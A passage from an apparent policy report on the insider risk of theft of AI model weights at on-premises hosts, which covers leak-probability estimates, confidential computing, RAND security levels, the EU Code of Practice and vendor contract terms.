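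These limits work poorly for model weights. An agent who photographs customer records steals them a few at a time, so a company that catches the agent after ten photographs has prevented most of the harm. A thief can't photograph 70 billion numbers, but an administrator who copies the model needs to succeed only once, and there may be no earlier thefts to notice.

The second case involves twin brothers who had worked for a contractor that hosted data for dozens of federal agencies. The US Justice Department charged them in December 2025. According to the charges, the contractor dismissed both in February 2025, and one then deleted about 96 government databases before the contractor had shut off all of the brothers' access. Some of the databases contained investigative files. Both brothers had pleaded guilty a decade earlier to crimes that included conspiring to break into government computers.

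The most urgent missing safeguard was a simple one: the contractor should have cut off all the brothers' accounts before or as it told them they had lost their jobs. Their earlier convictions also raise the question of how they got such access. A criminal-record check can find a conviction, but somebody then has to decide whether it matters for the particular job. The brothers are accused chiefly of destruction, with revenge as the alleged motive. A dismissed host administrator would more likely do harm by copying the model, and the same few minutes of leftover access could be enough to start the copy.

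North Korean IT workers present a different problem, because the employer doesn't know whom it has hired. They take remote jobs under false identities and send much of their pay to the North Korean government. In July 2025, an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies, in a scheme that brought in over $17 million. Most seem to have wanted the wages, although American authorities have accused some of stealing data and extorting their employers.

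The companies had no reliable way to check that the person doing the work was the person named in the documents. An ordinary background check can make this worse, because it examines the record of an innocent American whose name the worker is using and finds nothing wrong. Meeting new employees in person would expose most impostors. For a hosted model, the risk is mainly in jobs that need only logical access, because a technician who replaces drives has to come to the site.

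In all three cases, the victims' main weakness was how they managed people who had been given access properly, or at least through the usual procedure. Better protection against hackers would not have stopped the support agents or the brothers. But these cases were chosen as instructive failures, and nobody reports on outsourcing firms whose staff steal nothing, so we can't use them to estimate how common such incidents are.

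### What surveys of insiders can measure

The 2025 edition of an annual study by Verizon, the American telecoms company, covered 12,195 confirmed data breaches and found that a third party had some part in 30% of them, up from 15% the year before. Verizon's definition of third-party involvement is broad and includes breaches in which criminals exploited a flaw in a supplier's software, though the figure is often quoted as a measure of the danger from contractors. The study also can't be used to estimate what share of suppliers cause a breach, because it starts from breaches that somebody discovered and that reached Verizon or its partners.

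The Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, studies insiders more directly. Its 2025 report, sponsored by the insider-risk company DTEX, counted 7,868 incidents at 349 organisations, or about 23 each, and estimated that they cost each organisation an average of $17.4 million a year. More than half of the incidents came from carelessness and about a quarter from malice. The rest mostly involved outsiders who had tricked an employee or stolen a password.

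Ponemon recruited only organisations that had already had at least one serious insider incident, so these numbers don't describe a typical company. Selecting organisations this way is sensible for studying what incidents cost, but it can't show how common they are. The costs are the organisations' own estimates, and the sponsor sells products meant to reduce them.

Neither study separates administrators from other employees. An incident may be an email sent to the wrong address, which has little in common with copying a closed model. There is no base rate for weight theft, because calculating one would require knowing how many people have been able to copy a closed model, for how long, and how many of them did. No developer publishes the first two figures, and a developer may not know the third.

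The Miqu leak isn't a sound basis for estimating a rate either, because the number of people with access is unknown and Mistral is the example only because it had a leak. If, as a guess, Mistral's "few selected customers" were ten companies, each with 15 people who could reach the files, then 150 people had access for four months, or 50 person-years in total. One leak in 50 person-years is a rate of 2% per person per year, which would make on-premises deployment of closed models almost impossible. Including every developer that shared a model privately without a leak would lower the rate, but nobody knows by how much.

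### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example can still show how a small risk per person adds up. Suppose a developer has 200 hosts, each host has 15 administrators who could copy the weights, and each administrator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. All three numbers are assumptions. The number of hosts is based on the roughly 200 organisations that had access to Mythos in June 2026, although those organisations use the model without holding its weights. There is no data behind the chance of a leak.

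There are then 200 × 15 = 3,000 people. Each has a 0.9999 chance of not leaking the model this year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 74%. The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^3000 ≈ 26%

The developer can reduce this chance by letting fewer people reach the weights or by choosing people who are less likely to leak them. With half as many people, the chance falls to about 14%. If screening removes a third of each person's risk, it falls to about 18%, though screening may not achieve that much. The table includes these results and others, on the same assumptions except where noted.

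| Assumption | Expected leaks per year | Chance of at least one leak per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 people, 1 in 10,000 each | 0.30 | 26% |
| Half as many people | 0.15 | 14% |
| Screening removes a third of the risk | 0.20 | 18% |
| Half as many people, and screening | 0.10 | 10% |
| Risk per person of 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Risk per person of 1 in 1,000 | 3.00 | 95% |

The last two rows show why the 26% is not a reliable forecast. If the guess about the risk per person is wrong by a factor of ten, the answer could be anywhere from 3% to 95%. The comparisons between safeguards are more reliable. As long as the risks are small, the result depends almost entirely on the expected number of leaks, which is the number of people multiplied by the risk per person, so halving either has the same effect. Halving the number of people reduces the risk more than screening does in this example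 only because screening is assumed to cut the risk per person by a third.

A developer can check whether a host has cut its list of administrators from 15 to seven, but it would need many years and many leaks to learn whether screening had removed a third of the risk. This is a good reason to begin by reducing the number of people with access. However, a very small team may leave one person in control of everything, and the calculation assumes that the people who remain are no more likely to leak the model than before.

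The assumption that everyone poses an equal risk is certainly false, but it hardly affects the chance of at least one leak. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 people account for half of the expected leaks, perhaps because they are in debt or about to lose their jobs. The chance is still about 26%, but the benefit of removing someone's access now depends on who that person is. Removing access for those 30 would reduce the chance to about 14%, as much as removing it for 1,500 people at random would on average. Removing it for 1,500 of the others would reduce the chance only to about 20%. The value of screening therefore depends on how well it can identify the 30.

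The assumption that people act independently is a more serious problem. Colleagues influence one another, as the allegations about TaskUs's team leaders illustrate, and several hosts may use the same outsourcing firm. If each person's risk stays at 1 in 10,000 but leaks tend to happen together, the chance of at least one leak in a year is lower than 26%, because the leaks are concentrated in fewer incidents. In the extreme case where all 15 administrators at a host either leak the model together or not at all, the chance is about 2%. Real connections between people are unlikely to help the developer this much, because they can also raise each person's risk above 1 in 10,000. For example, a criminal group that offers bribes to administrators at fifty hosts makes all of them more likely to leak the model.

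The calculation also covers only one year. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one leak over five years is about 78%. But a model loses value as better ones appear, so a leak in the fifth year may harm the developer as little as the miqu leak seems to have harmed Mistral. The danger is greatest when a developer gives its newest model to many hosts at once.

The risk to any one host is much smaller. If each of its 15 administrators has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the model in a given year, the host's risk is about 0.15% a year, or one leak in roughly 670 years. An IT manager could reasonably decide that this doesn't justify the cost of more staff checks, particularly since the model belongs to someone else. But across 200 such hosts, the developer has about a one in four chance a year of losing its weights.

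## Which people must still be trusted when the weights are encrypted?

Encryption can stop most host administrators from reading the weights, but the developer still has to trust whoever controls the decryption key, the engineers who write the software that runs the model, and anyone who can open the server. In Google's connected version, the key can stay with Google. An air-gapped system needs some way to release the key inside the building, which may give the host's staff control of it.

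Chips need the decrypted weights to calculate an answer, so even if the disk is encrypted, the weights sit decrypted in memory for as long as the model is in use. Confidential computing is meant to stop administrators from reading that memory. The processor encrypts the memory with a key that the administrator can't obtain, and the GPU keeps its unencrypted copy of the weights in private memory.

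### How a protected server starts

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a reference architecture, a design that other companies can follow, in which the AI model runs inside a confidential virtual machine. This is a simulated computer that shares the physical server with the host's software, but the host's software can't read its memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPU can't provide this protection alone and has to work with a similar feature in an Intel or AMD processor.

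Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how the key reaches the machine. Combined with NVIDIA's design, the sequence is:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the host, along with the software that will run them. The host can keep the encrypted files on an ordinary disk.
2. A host administrator starts the software as a confidential virtual machine on approved hardware.
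3. The hardware calculates short codes, called measurements, from the software it has loaded, and signs a report containing them. The report also includes a temporary public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this virtual machine can read.
4. A key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the developer's approved list. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back.
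5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, passes them to the GPU over a protected channel and begins answering prompts.

Steps 3 and 4 are remote attestation and key release. If an administrator changes the software to save the decrypted weights to a disk, the measurements change and the key service does not send the key. A thief who copies the encrypted files can't use them without the key, but might keep them in the hope of getting it later.

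In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, each party has a limited job. The table gives the parties that matter most for the weights.

| Party | Trusted to | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Define the approved software and the conditions for releasing the key | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Platform operator (the host's administrators) | Start the system correctly and keep it running | Unencrypted weights, keys or decrypted memory |
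| Key-release authority | Enforce the developer's conditions and keep a record | Administering the host or virtual machine, by default |
| Supplier of the security software | Implement the protections correctly and patch them | Keys in live use, unless it runs the key service |
| Customer, as owner of the data | Decide which data goes in and which logs to keep | Unencrypted weights or keys |

The platform operator and the key-release authority must be separate. If a small company gives both jobs to one engineer, that engineer can approve altered software and then run it.

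Host administrators can still switch the server off or block its network, and NVIDIA doesn't claim to prevent this. It also doesn't claim to protect the weights from physical attack, side channels (indirect clues, such as timing, that reveal what a chip is processing), a compromised key-release administrator, or flaws in the software that runs the model.

### The people behind the key and the software

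A key-release administrator can misuse the key without seeing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the policy for releasing the key can give themselves permission to decrypt the weights. They list recruiting insiders as one way an attacker might get this access. A developer should therefore want very few people in this role, preferably its own employees, and a rule that no one can change the policy alone.

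Who must be trusted depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for it: a cloud account, a separate machine belonging to the developer, and the protected environment itself. The cloud account is the most convenient, but it requires trust in the cloud company and in the developer's account administrators. A separate machine removes the cloud company's access, but it requires building a secure service and connecting to it over a network. Putting the service inside the protected environment keeps the key there too, but is difficult to engineer. If anyone except the developer controls the service and only software rules protect the key, that party can technically decrypt any weights it obtains. This is a serious problem for on-premises deployment, where the obvious person to run a local key service is a host administrator.

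The developer's programmers must also be trusted. Attestation proves which program is running but not that it is safe, so the key service will release the key to approved software even if it has a serious flaw. The people who compile the program must be trusted too, because they could add something that isn't in the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that several parties build the program independently and compare the results. They also warn that if the developer fixes a flaw but forgets to remove the old version from the approved list, an attacker can start the old version and still receive the key.

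Finally, everyone depends on the chip makers. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Greek security firm CENSUS, tested Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud. The basic attestation process worked as expected, but outsiders couldn't fully verify some of the firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. The signing process also concentrated trust in the manufacturers. CENSUS therefore advises customers to check the measurements themselves instead of relying on an attestation service's result. A developer can follow this advice, but it must still trust Intel's employees without being able to vet them.

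### Why physical access matters more on the host's premises

A design that doesn't account for physical attack leaves a much bigger gap on a customer's premises, such as a bank's server room, than in a cloud company's data centre. An outsider who wants to tamper with a server in the data centre first has to get past the guards. The technician who replaces server parts at the bank is already inside, has a reason to open the machine, and can come back.

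In 2025, academic researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server's memory connections could defeat the protections on recent Intel and AMD processors. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND's report on securing weights calls for protection against physical attacks at its two highest security levels, which are meant for models with dangerous capabilities.

Most repair technicians couldn't carry out such an attack on their own, so confidential computing still makes theft much harder for a resentful employee acting on impulse. But outsiders who recruit a technician can supply the expertise and equipment themselves, and need the technician only for access. Supervising repairs and checking who makes them is therefore still worthwhile, even when nobody on the host's staff can log in and read the weights.

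### Google's connected server

Google says its connected version of Gemini uses confidential virtual machines and Intel's remote attestation to protect the weights while they are in use. The server must stay in contact with Google through what Google Cloud calls a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes.

The heartbeat makes a stolen server much less useful, since the server will stop running Gemini after thirty minutes unless the thief can restore the connection. It presumably also lets Google cut off a customer who breaks the contract. But the heartbeat can't prevent an attack on a server that is still connected. An administrator trying to steal the weights has no reason to unplug the network, so the thirty-minute limit doesn't restrict how long they have to do it.

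The connection lets Google keep the key service, and the people who administer it, away from the host. Google doesn't say in its overview whether it does this. If it does, the host's remote administrators can disrupt the service but shouldn't be able to read the weights by ordinary means. The host's main insider risk is then the people with physical access.

Security updates still depend partly on the customer. In its August 2026 cloud release notes, Google reported a vulnerability in the firmware for TDX, the Intel feature that protects confidential virtual machines. Because Google Cloud leaves hardware maintenance to the customer, the customer's staff may have to install some firmware updates. A well-designed key service could withhold the key until those updates are installed.

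### Google's air-gapped racks

It is unclear whether Google's air-gapped racks use confidential computing for Gemini. When Google launched Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud in August 2025, it said the platform supported confidential computing on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The announcement covered the connected and air-gapped versions, but Google didn't specify which used it. Dell advertises "end-to-end" confidential computing for Gemini on its servers, but doesn't distinguish between the versions either. Google Cloud's datasheet for the air-gapped racks lists secure boot, which checks the software as a machine starts, and encryption for stored and transmitted data, but not confidential computing.

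Storage encryption alone doesn't determine who must be trusted. According to Google's *Encryption at rest*, the air-gapped system encrypts customers' stored data with keys held in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device. Platform administrators can monitor, audit and delete these keys. Deleting a key makes the data unreadable but doesn't give anyone a copy. However, the encryption mainly covers content that customers create or supply, whereas Gemini's weights come from Google. It also applies to disks and backups rather than memory.

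Without confidential computing, the infrastructure operators are the people Google most needs to trust. Google (2025) calls this role the system's highest-level administrator. Unusual privileged access, such as for emergency repairs, requires approval from more than one person, and a second person must take part. The permissions are temporary, the system records what the operator does, and the account is reset afterwards. These controls make it harder for one operator to steal the weights alone. They work less well if both people work for the same outsourcing firm and have agreed to share a bribe.

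If the racks do use confidential computing, they still need a way to check the hardware and release the key without contacting Google. Attestation often relies on online services for the latest reference measurements and lists of withdrawn certificates. A local key service could replace these, with staff bringing in updated lists on a portable drive. Alternatively, a Google employee could visit to approve each start, which would be safer but impractical if the system had to restart at night. Google doesn't explain in its public descriptions of the racks which method, if any, it uses.

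A local key service would bring back the problem that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, unless Google kept control of it. A hardware security module could make the key much harder to extract, but someone would still administer the module and decide which software could use it. The local service could also keep trusting firmware with a known flaw until someone delivered the new list, so the person who carries the drive is important even when the weights on it are encrypted.

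### Cirrascale's disappearing model

Cirrascale makes stronger claims for its Gemini appliance. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat in April 2026 that the model stays in memory and is never kept on permanent storage, so "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone" (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*). According to the same article, if someone interferes with the protections, the machine shuts down, records the violation and must go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) repeated the main claims two days later.

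Losing the model at power-off would protect it if someone unplugged the server and carried it away, but not if someone attacked the server while it was running. VentureBeat asserts that even physical possession of the appliance doesn't give access to the model, which goes further than Driggers's quoted words. That is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's exclusion of physical attack, since the appliance uses NVIDIA's GPUs. The tamper response may make such an attack harder, but Cirrascale's account doesn't include test results.

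It is also unclear from the account how the model returns after a power cut. If no copy remains on the appliance, it must get one from elsewhere, which would be difficult without a network. Perhaps an encrypted copy stays on a drive and only the readable copy disappears. Driggers said that loading a new version requires a connection to Google, which can be private. For customers who never allow a connection, Cirrascale replaces the whole server. This arrangement doesn't obviously fit with Google's 30-minute rule for customer-owned servers, so the disconnected appliance may use a different form of attestation.

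Replacing servers also gives more people a chance to handle them. If the old server is wiped before it leaves, as Driggers promised, the courier shouldn't be able to recover the model. The new server arrives with a model already loaded in some form, so it must be delivered with more care than an ordinary server.

### Cohere and Mistral on the customer's hardware

It is also unclear whether Cohere or Mistral offers comparable protection on customers' own hardware. Cohere's licence key doesn't protect the weights on a running server. Either company could follow NVIDIA's design, send encrypted weights and keep control of the key service. If a customer set up confidential computing itself, this might protect the weights from a hosting firm, but the customer's key administrators could still decrypt them.

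### Who needs personnel safeguards in each design

The table assumes that the protections work as intended wherever a product uses them. "Personnel safeguards" here means measures such as screening, supervision and limits on working alone.

| Design | People at the host who most need safeguards | People elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Google connected server | Technicians who open, repair or move it | Google's key administrators and programmers |
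| Google air-gapped, without confidential computing | Infrastructure operators, and anyone else who can reach the model's files or memory | Google's programmers, and any partner's operators who log in remotely |
| Google air-gapped, with confidential computing | Local key administrators, technicians with physical access and staff who bring in updates | Google's programmers |
| Cirrascale appliance | Technicians at whichever site holds it, and any local key administrators | Google's programmers and key administrators, and delivery staff |
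| Cohere or Mistral, without confidential computing | Every administrator of the server, container store, backups and test machines | Outsourced administrators who log in remotely |
| Cohere or Mistral, with the developer holding the key | Technicians who open, repair or move the server | The developer's key administrators and programmers |

Confidential computing could considerably reduce the number of people who need safeguards. In the earlier example, 3,000 administrators at 200 hosts created a 26% chance of at least one leak a year. Suppose confidential computing prevented leaks by everyone except the three people at each host who could open the server. That would leave 600 people, and with the same assumed risk for each, the chance would fall to about 6%. The three people at each host may well be repair technicians from an outside firm, whom the host's own hiring checks would not have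 covered.

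## What level of personnel security do rules and safety frameworks ask for?

The most detailed public guidance on protecting model weights asks AI companies to run background checks on all employees, and to keep screening those with access to the weights. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also asks for background checks on people with such access. Neither makes clear whether these checks should cover a customer's administrators, who don't work for the developer.

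### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

Many of the terms used in weight security come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which is based largely on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them, from guessing a password to a military takeover of the building. It also sorts attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 ("operational capacity"), by the money, time and skill they could put into one operation. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes, so a system at SL3 should stop most attackers up to OC3.

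RAND puts insiders in OC3, alongside criminal gangs and industrial spies. An insider usually has less money and expertise than a gang but starts with access that the gang would have to obtain. SL3 is therefore the first level meant to stop insiders, and RAND warns that they are "one of the biggest risks" for a system at SL2.

The experts also estimated how likely each attack was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. They counted an attack as a success if it helped the thief towards the weights, even if other steps remained. Their estimates, which are rough averages of opinion, were 60 to 80% for bribery and extortion by the most capable OC3 attackers. For getting an accomplice hired, the estimates were below 20% for the same attackers but above 80% for the most capable states. A check at hiring is aimed mainly at planted accomplices, so it does little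 about bribery and extortion, which are more likely to work for gangs.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The last column of the table is a judgement about a typical company's IT department and is not part of RAND's framework.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main personnel measures | Could an ordinary IT department meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs with up to $1,000 | Basic security training for new employees | Yes |
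| SL2 | A capable individual with up to $10,000 | Regular training for everyone; mock phishing attacks | Yes, perhaps with outside help |
| SL3 | Insiders, and gangs with up to $1 million | Background checks for all employees; extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights; limits on how many people have access | Only in part |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups with up to $10 million | Reliability programme and some monitoring for people with direct access; occasional integrity tests | No |
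| SL5 | The most capable states, with up to $1 billion | Nobody works on the system alone; bodyguards or similar protection for people who handle sensitive material | No |

An ordinary company could manage the cheaper parts of SL3. It can check new employees, have them sign a statement about the consequences of a leak, and require two people to approve changes to sensitive software. It can also teach staff to report worrying behaviour. According to a US Defense Department study cited by RAND, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data.

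The rest of SL3 is much harder to meet. It includes repeating extensive screening every six months, which few companies do for their database administrators. RAND also recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, and many customers' entire IT departments are smaller than that.

For SL4, RAND recommends a personnel security programme like the one the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons, if possible with help from counterintelligence agencies. A company that runs a car factory has no obvious way to get that help. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

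RAND offers the levels as a way to compare security measures with their likely results, and says they are not a standard. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the top two levels ranged from the view that SL3 is enough to stop any attacker to the view that no system would seriously hinder the most capable states.

### How RAND's levels apply to a host

SL3 allows only 20 people to copy the weights. Another limit allows 50 people to work with them directly on an isolated network. In the earlier example of 200 hosts, each host would be under the limit of 20, but the total of 3,000 people would be far over it, as would the 600 who remain with confidential computing. The total is the better number to compare with the limit, because a leak from any host releases the same weights.

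RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

One of the five settings RAND considers is on-premises deployment, in which "a separate organization runs the model independently". But RAND addresses its recommendations to AI developers, and they are awkward to apply to a host because they restrict third-party access. At SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, and at SL4, third parties may never have access to the weights or to the protected equipment that holds them.

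If a host counts as a third party in this sense, it falls short of SL3 when its administrators can read the weights, no matter how carefully it vets those staff. A developer could then reach SL3 only by preventing the host's staff from reading the weights, for example with confidential computing and a key that the developer controls. SL4 would be even harder to reach, because the host's staff have physical access to the equipment.

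One could instead treat the host as a supplier. SL3 requires any supplier whose employees could access the weights to have security equal to the developer's own. The host would then need its own background checks, screening every six months and a large security team. The supplier label more accurately describes how a hosting firm such as Cirrascale works with Google. Such a firm could spread the cost of these measures over many customers, unlike a small company with one server.

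At SL5, RAND expects on-premises copies to sit inside tamperproof hardware that can run the model but can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. So its long-term answer for hosts is mainly to remove staff's access to the weights, which makes vetting staff less important.

### What the 2026 report adds

On July 20, 2026, RAND extended the framework to the techniques and know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal these and defines five "insight security levels" on top of the levels for weights. Insider-threat programmes begin at the third level. The top two may require vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. RAND warns that some of this may be impossible without government help, and advises companies that might need it to start planning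 their personnel programmes years ahead.

The experts in this study rated two kinds of threat as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker: human intelligence, such as bribery, and weaknesses in an organisation's own staff and procedures. In 2024, RAND's experts had given amateurs and lone hackers less than a 20% chance of stealing weights through bribery. The difference makes sense, because an employee can reveal a technique in conversation, whereas stealing weights means getting a very large file out.

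A host's administrators usually know little about how the developer trained the model, so most of these measures are meant for the developer's researchers. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them, so a leak at a host could expose some of those techniques as well as the model.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most advanced models to protect them adequately against theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the chapter that deals with model weights.

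Signing the Code of Practice now carries some risk of scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026, as the date when the Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules for these models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the first use of those powers, a demand for information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, didn't name the companies.

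*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) asks each developer to state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders. Its main personnel measure is background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to "unreleased model parameters" (weights) or to the systems that control such access. The developer should also train people to recognise insider threats, test staff integrity periodically, and limit data centre access to the people needed there.

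These measures are similar to RAND's SL3 but less demanding. The list doesn't specify what a background check must include or how often to repeat it, so a developer could argue that one criminal-record search at hiring is enough. The Code does ask developers to report how far their security follows relevant guidance, and gives RAND's 2024 report as an example.

### Does the duty follow the weights into the building?

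A model licensed to customers has been sold but not published, so much depends on whether its weights still count as "unreleased".

The Code can be read as extending the developer's duty to hosts. Developers must protect a model until its weights are "publicly available for download or securely deleted", and delivering a copy to a bank does neither, so on this reading the duty continues. The Code also asks for a register of every device and location where weights are stored, which would be of little use if it left out customers' servers. According to the recitals in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees, and anyone interpreting the Code should keep its purpose in mind. A thief can do the same damage with weights from a customer's server as with weights from Google's, which supports applying the duty to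 both.

The argument that the developer's duty ends at delivery is based mainly on the wording of the insider measures. Their stated aim is to stop people who seek "work-related access with the Signatory", meaning the developer that signed. On this reading, they don't cover a bank's database administrator, who works for the bank. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, similarly summarises the security measures as including limits on "unmonitored internal access" to weights. A developer could also argue that it has no direct way to check another company's employees.

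The end point is stronger evidence because it sets how long the duty lasts, whereas the insider measures are only one way to meet it. Most plausibly, the developer must still protect a hosted copy but doesn't necessarily have to run background checks on the host's staff. The Code lets a developer replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, provided it explains the choice to the EU's AI Office.

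Confidential computing could provide most of that explanation for Google's connected server. An air-gapped system whose operators work for a partner and can read the weights would be harder to explain, unless the partner vets them. Cohere would need its customers' help even to complete the register of locations, because the customers decide where to keep their copies.

Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover even models that a company never releases publicly. A company that licenses its model privately to a handful of customers would have a weak case for an exemption.

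The voluntary *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* applies more directly to the host. Its first principle covers "System Operators" as well as developers, and a company that runs a model on its own servers is an operator in the ordinary sense. But this principle concerns awareness of threats, not staff vetting.

### Models the EU code leaves out

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about five to 15 developers would have such models, so Cohere's signature doesn't prove that the chapter covers any of its models.

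The security commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, and this second exemption may matter more. Mistral Medium 3 is probably exempt, since Mistral has published the weights of its successor. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model on Google's connected server, may well be exempt too, given its age and how closely open models follow closed ones in capability. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the larger Claude models are more likely to be covered.

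This exemption is reasonable for a code about public safety, because a thief gains no dangerous ability from a model that is worse than a free one. The developer still loses a product it was selling, and for many of the older models on customers' premises, that commercial loss may be the only reason to ask the host for background checks.

### Developers' own frameworks and American state laws

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on RAND's. It recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Since RAND's SL2 leaves out insiders, a Gemini model could reach the weapons threshold and the recommended level would still not require any background checks. Google may do more in practice. A recommended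 level makes most sense if it applies to every copy of the weights, because a thief will look for the least protected one.

Cohere and Mistral have signed the EU Code, so they must adopt a framework for any of their models that poses systemic risk. The framework must describe the security measures they would need as the risk rises.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must cover how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law doesn't prescribe background checks or any other personnel measure. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, so it may not cover the smaller models that companies host.

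SB 53 treats making a model available to a third party as deploying it, but deploying a model isn't the same as releasing its weights. A customer who uses Gemini over the internet never receives the weights. When a model runs on the customer's own premises, whether its weights have been released could depend on the design. If the host holds only encrypted files and Google keeps the key, Google can reasonably say that the weights are still unreleased and that its duty under the law continues. If the host's engineers can open the files, a developer has a better argument that it has released the weights to that customer and that its duty has ended. That would be perverse, because the duty would end for the less protected copy.

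New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, so the same question is likely to arise there. The version legislators passed in June covered protections for models "within the large developer's control". Under that wording, a developer would have struggled to claim control of an air-gapped system that it could neither reach nor switch off.

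## What do the published contracts require of the customer's staff?

None of the contracts that Google, Mistral and Cohere publish for on-premises models requires the customer to run background checks on its administrators. Google asks the most of its customers, who must limit access to people who need it, keep access logs and lock the server room. Mistral relies mainly on confidentiality clauses, and Cohere leaves security almost entirely to the customer.

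Google sets out its requirements in the *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, which don't cover the connected server. Mistral AI's additional terms (2026), effective March 25, cover products on the customer's own infrastructure. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), effective May 28, cover products that a customer gets through a cloud company or a reseller. Cohere's Client License Agreement, updated on July 20, 2026, also covers purchases through resellers.

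A customer usually signs other documents too. Mistral's March terms, for example, supplement a main agreement, where confidentiality and deletion duties normally appear. "Not covered" in the table therefore means only that the listed document doesn't include the duty.

| Subject | Google, air-gapped | Mistral, customer's infrastructure | Mistral, through a partner | Cohere, through a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
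| Who may have access | A "reasonable number" of people who need it; no list of names | Not covered | Directors, employees and consultants, as far as necessary | Employees and contractors; one person per login |
| Background checks | None | None | None | None |
| Subcontractors | May use the software | Not covered | Consultants need a written confidentiality agreement | Contractors may be users |
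| Security training | None | None | None | None |
| Physical security | Secured rooms, surveillance, visitor escorts, custody records | Not covered | No specific measures; protection must match the customer's own similar secrets | Client "solely responsible" |
| Incident notice | Promptly | Immediately, even for a suspected incident | Immediately | None |
| Audit | Under a "Reporting Verification" term in another document | Once a year, with 10 business days' notice | Once a year, with 30 business days' notice; only for reseller purchases on the customer's infrastructure | With 10 days' notice |
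| Deletion when the contract ends | Required, with no deadline | Not covered | Within 7 days, with a certificate | Within 5 days, with a certificate on request |

### Google operates Gemini itself

Google has advertised a choice of operators for its air-gapped system, but its contract provides the generative models behind its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform API only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution". The customer sends prompts through the API, gets no licence to the models themselves and may not download any part of them.

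The infrastructure operators, who have the most access to Gemini's weights, should therefore be Google's staff, not the customer's. Google leaves the definition of a Google-Operated Solution to the customer's main agreement, so it is unclear whether a partner such as Proximus could do the work on Google's behalf.

This is a stronger safeguard than anything Google asks of the customer's own staff, because it removes most of them from the work. But the customer's staff still control the building, and the platform administrators may manage storage and backups. The ban on downloading makes it a breach of contract for them to copy the weights, but doesn't physically prevent it.

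Google doesn't put the same limit on its other closed models. If a service permits it, a customer can export a Google model it has trained further on its own data, and Google then licenses that model as ordinary software. In these cases the customer's administrators may hold a complete copy, so the rules on staff access matter more.

### Who may have access

Google requires the customer to restrict access to Google's software and models to "Designated Persons", the employees or agents who need it to deploy or maintain the service. Only they may copy, download, back up or change the software and models, or physically access the machines and drives that store them.

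The customer doesn't have to write a list or send one to Google, although the name suggests one. Google doesn't define a "reasonable number". Each customer could designate 20 people, the maximum RAND's SL3 allows to copy the weights, and reasonably claim to have complied.

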